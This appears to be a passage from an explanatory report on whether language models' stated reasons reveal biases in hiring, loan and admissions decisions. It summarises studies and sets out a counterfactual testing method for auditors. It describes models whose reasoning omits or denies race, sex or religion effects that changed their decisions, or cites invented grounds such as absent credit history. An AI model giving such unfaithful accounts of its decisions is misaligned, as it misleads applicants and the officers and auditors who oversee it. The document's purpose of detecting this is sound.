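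The models' stated reasons gave no sign that race or sex affected their decisions. In one set-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, which reasons before it answers, selected Black and female candidates for interview 10–11 percentage points more often. The researchers read its reasoning for the 63 résumés on which the decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and found no mention of either.

They also removed the names and added a line about membership of a college's alumni network. Some résumés named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory, which are of similar standing and in the same cities. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. The researchers had good reason to think that race was involved, although a college can signal other things too. When they neutralised the patterns in open models' internal activity that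 distinguish Black from white names, the effect of the college was greatly reduced.

### Biases that seven models left out of their reasons

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) describes an automated search for such omissions. One language model proposed features that might affect a decision, and another wrote two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without. The researchers then ran both versions through the model under test. They counted a feature as an unmentioned bias if it moved decisions significantly in one direction and the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

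The study tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on three tasks. The table gives the unmentioned biases by sex and by race or ethnicity. All of these biases favoured women or minority applicants.

| Task | Number of applications | Sex: models and size | Race or ethnicity: models and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 of 7, 2.8–5.1 points | 5 of 7, 2.7–5.1 points |
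| Loan approval | 2,500 | 5 of 7, 1.5–2.8 points | 2 of 7, 2.0–6.0 points |
| University admission | 1,500 | 3 of 7, 2.6–6.0 points | 4 of 7, 2.6–5.8 points |

Two loan files differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across the task, its approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

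The loan and admissions files were synthetic, and changing a name can alter more than the researchers intend. They discarded 42% of the proposed features for that reason. To test their method, they secretly instructed a model to be biased. The method detected 85% of those biases, so the table probably understates the problem.

One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, had few unmentioned biases because it discussed demographics so often. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But in loan decisions it would note an applicant's background and call it irrelevant. The researchers counted this as a mention, so Grok could still have a bias that its reasoning denied. A loan officer who read such a denial might be more confident in the score than an officer who read nothing about race.

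The omission matters whichever group gains. If the bank refused a man because of his sex, he would have as little chance of finding out as the woman in the running example. The direction of bias also varies between attributes. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones, and that training to follow human preferences made them more sensitive to all three attributes. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés with sociocultural cues and found that asking for a rationale reduced bias in some models and increased it in others.

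### Evidence that models' reasons are informative

A language model's explanation can help an observer predict the model's answers to similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases. The observer, another language model, saw one case and the first model's answer to it, then guessed that model's answer to the other. The models' own explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the wrong guesses. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, so a model's own explanations seem to contain some self-knowledge.

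Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning every observer guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved to save the women. But protected attributes were not the usual cause of misleading explanations. When the task was to predict people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made explanations more misleading, but changes in sex, race or age did not.

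This is compatible with the zero mentions in 63 résumés if the two studies measured different things. A bias of two percentage points changes about one loan decision in 50. An explanation that omits the bias can still predict the other 49, so it would do well on a test of average usefulness. Such an explanation is useful to an officer who wants to know roughly which factors a model relies on, but it is a poor way to find a small bias that the model has been trained not to express.

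### Results on newer models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025, and the newest results on bias are mixed. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on 572 CVs for 11 jobs. Adding a line with a candidate's sex, ethnicity or origin, or a name that signalled one of them, had no statistically significant effect on scores or rankings. But the study did not compare the models' reasons with their decisions. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests of whether its models' reasoning is faithful. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently.

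Small models that a lender could run on its own computers can do much worse. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four such models real mortgage applications in two versions. One version had the details of a mostly minority neighbourhood, and the other had those of a mostly white neighbourhood with similar relative income. Three of the models rejected the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points.

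The fourth, Mistral-7B, refused both versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it chose "Other" as a reason 51% of the time with the original neighbourhood and 8% with the white one. A model adapted for finance cited applicants' credit history as a reason for refusal more often in minority neighbourhoods, although the files contained no credit history, so an officer would have received an unsound reason that looked ordinary. The files also lacked credit scores and savings, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood than they would with a full application.

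Even a bank that keeps its logistic model may use a language model to turn the list of contributions into readable prose. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested five language models on this task. The scoring models did not use protected attributes, and the prompts said so. The writers made two kinds of mistake that matter here:

- **Citing an attribute that the scoring model did not use.** GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of its explanations to students in poor health. In nearly half of those, it claimed that their health affected the result.
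- **Reassuring people without being asked.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of white ones, that attributes such as race had played no role.

The reassurance was accurate about the scoring model's inputs, but the model could still rely on proxies for race, so the writer claimed more than they could know. For the retrained loan model, "your sex played no role" would be true of the inputs but badly misleading about why the loan was refused.

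### How to test for reliance without an explanation

The experiments on hiring and loans found biases by changing the applicant and watching the decision, which any organisation with access to a model can do. For a language model that recommends loans, the test has five steps:

1. Collect a large set of real applications.
2. Make two versions of each, one for a woman and one for a man. Change only the sex and whatever signals it, such as the first name and pronouns.
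3. Run both versions with the same instructions, and record the decisions.
4. Count the pairs in which the decision changed, separately for each direction.
5. Run one version again with nothing changed, to see how often the decision changes by chance.

Suppose the bank does this with 1,000 applications.

| | Man's version approved | Man's version refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman's version approved** | 540 | 15 |
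| **Woman's version refused** | 45 | 400 |

The decision changed in 60 pairs, or 6%. That alone is weak evidence that sex affected the decisions, because 40 of the 1,000 decisions change when the bank reruns the women's versions unaltered. The direction of the changes is more informative. The model approved only the man's version in 45 of the 60 pairs and only the woman's in 15, whereas chance should produce about as many of each. If sex made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. Overall, the model approves 58.5% of the men's versions and 55.5% of the women's, a gap of three points. The bank can also read the model's reasons in the 60 pairs. If only three mention sex, the reasons would have been a very poor guide to the bias.

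Skipping the fifth step can lead to false alarms. Ul Haq and colleagues ran unchanged CVs seven times and compared each run's shortlist of five with the average. About 30% of GPT-6 Luna's shortlist changed from run to run, and 18% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Changing a candidate's demographics knocked 25–50% of shortlisted candidates off the list with Luna and 4–15% with Sol, which is roughly what rerunning the same CVs might do.

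For the same reason, one changed decision can't show that a particular woman lost her loan because of her sex. The bank would have to run both versions of her file many times and compare the approval rates. With the logistic model, one rerun is enough because the same file always gets the same score.

### What the test can miss

In the retrained loan model, changing the applicant's sex has no effect, because the model is not given it. Changing her college to a mixed one raises her total to +0.2 and gets her the loan. The test therefore finds a proxy only if someone thinks to change it. A positive result can also be ambiguous, since a different college may suggest a different quality of education, and a name can signal class, age or nationality as well as sex.

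A harder problem arises when other facts in the file depend on the attribute. Suppose the applicant took time out to raise children, and would not have done so if she were a man. A tester who changes only her college gets +0.2, or 55%. One who also removes the employment gap gets +0.7, or 67%. The first tester measures how the model treats a man with her record, and the second measures how it treats a man with the record she might have had if she were male. Lending data cannot determine which comparison is fair, and the second also requires a theory of how her life would have differed.

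A protected attribute can affect a decision more through other facts than it does directly. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) analysed real US mortgage applications and estimated that race affected denial rates by at least 1.9 percentage points directly, and by 6.1 points through other facts, such as debts and credit scores. SHAP attributed only 0.8 points to race. A test that changed an applicant's race but not their debts or credit score could find the direct effect but would miss the indirect one.

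### What a missing line means for each position

An explanation that doesn't mention sex is therefore not evidence that the model ignored it. This is most a problem for those who favor disclosure, because an officer who sometimes sees "Sex (woman): −0.5" will naturally assume that a file without that line is free of bias. Disclosure could then make the officer less suspicious of the retrained model than of the original. The bank could show the test's result instead, such as "With a mixed college: 55%, approve". But it would have to choose the proxies in advance and explain why they matter, and with a language model it would need many runs for each file.

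An explanation that omits an attribute the model used is less of a problem for those who would keep the attribute from the reviewer, since they never wanted the officer to see it. But they depend on the bank correcting the model first. If the bank checks its explanations, finds no protected attribute and concludes that there is nothing to correct, the applicant will still be refused. Filtering the word "sex" out of a language model's reasons would not help her either, because the reasons may never have included it.

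The strongest practical argument for involving auditors is that they can run the test on thousands of files without relying on the model's explanations. An auditor who only reads logs of explanations will miss the same problems as the officer. The auditing procedure described earlier has this weakness too, because it holds a case for the auditor when neutralising the sex term would change the recommendation. The retrained model has no sex term, so the system would send this applicant's refusal straight to the officer. The bank would have to extend the check to test changes to likely proxies for sex, or wait for the gap between women's and men's approval rates to appear in the monthly figures.
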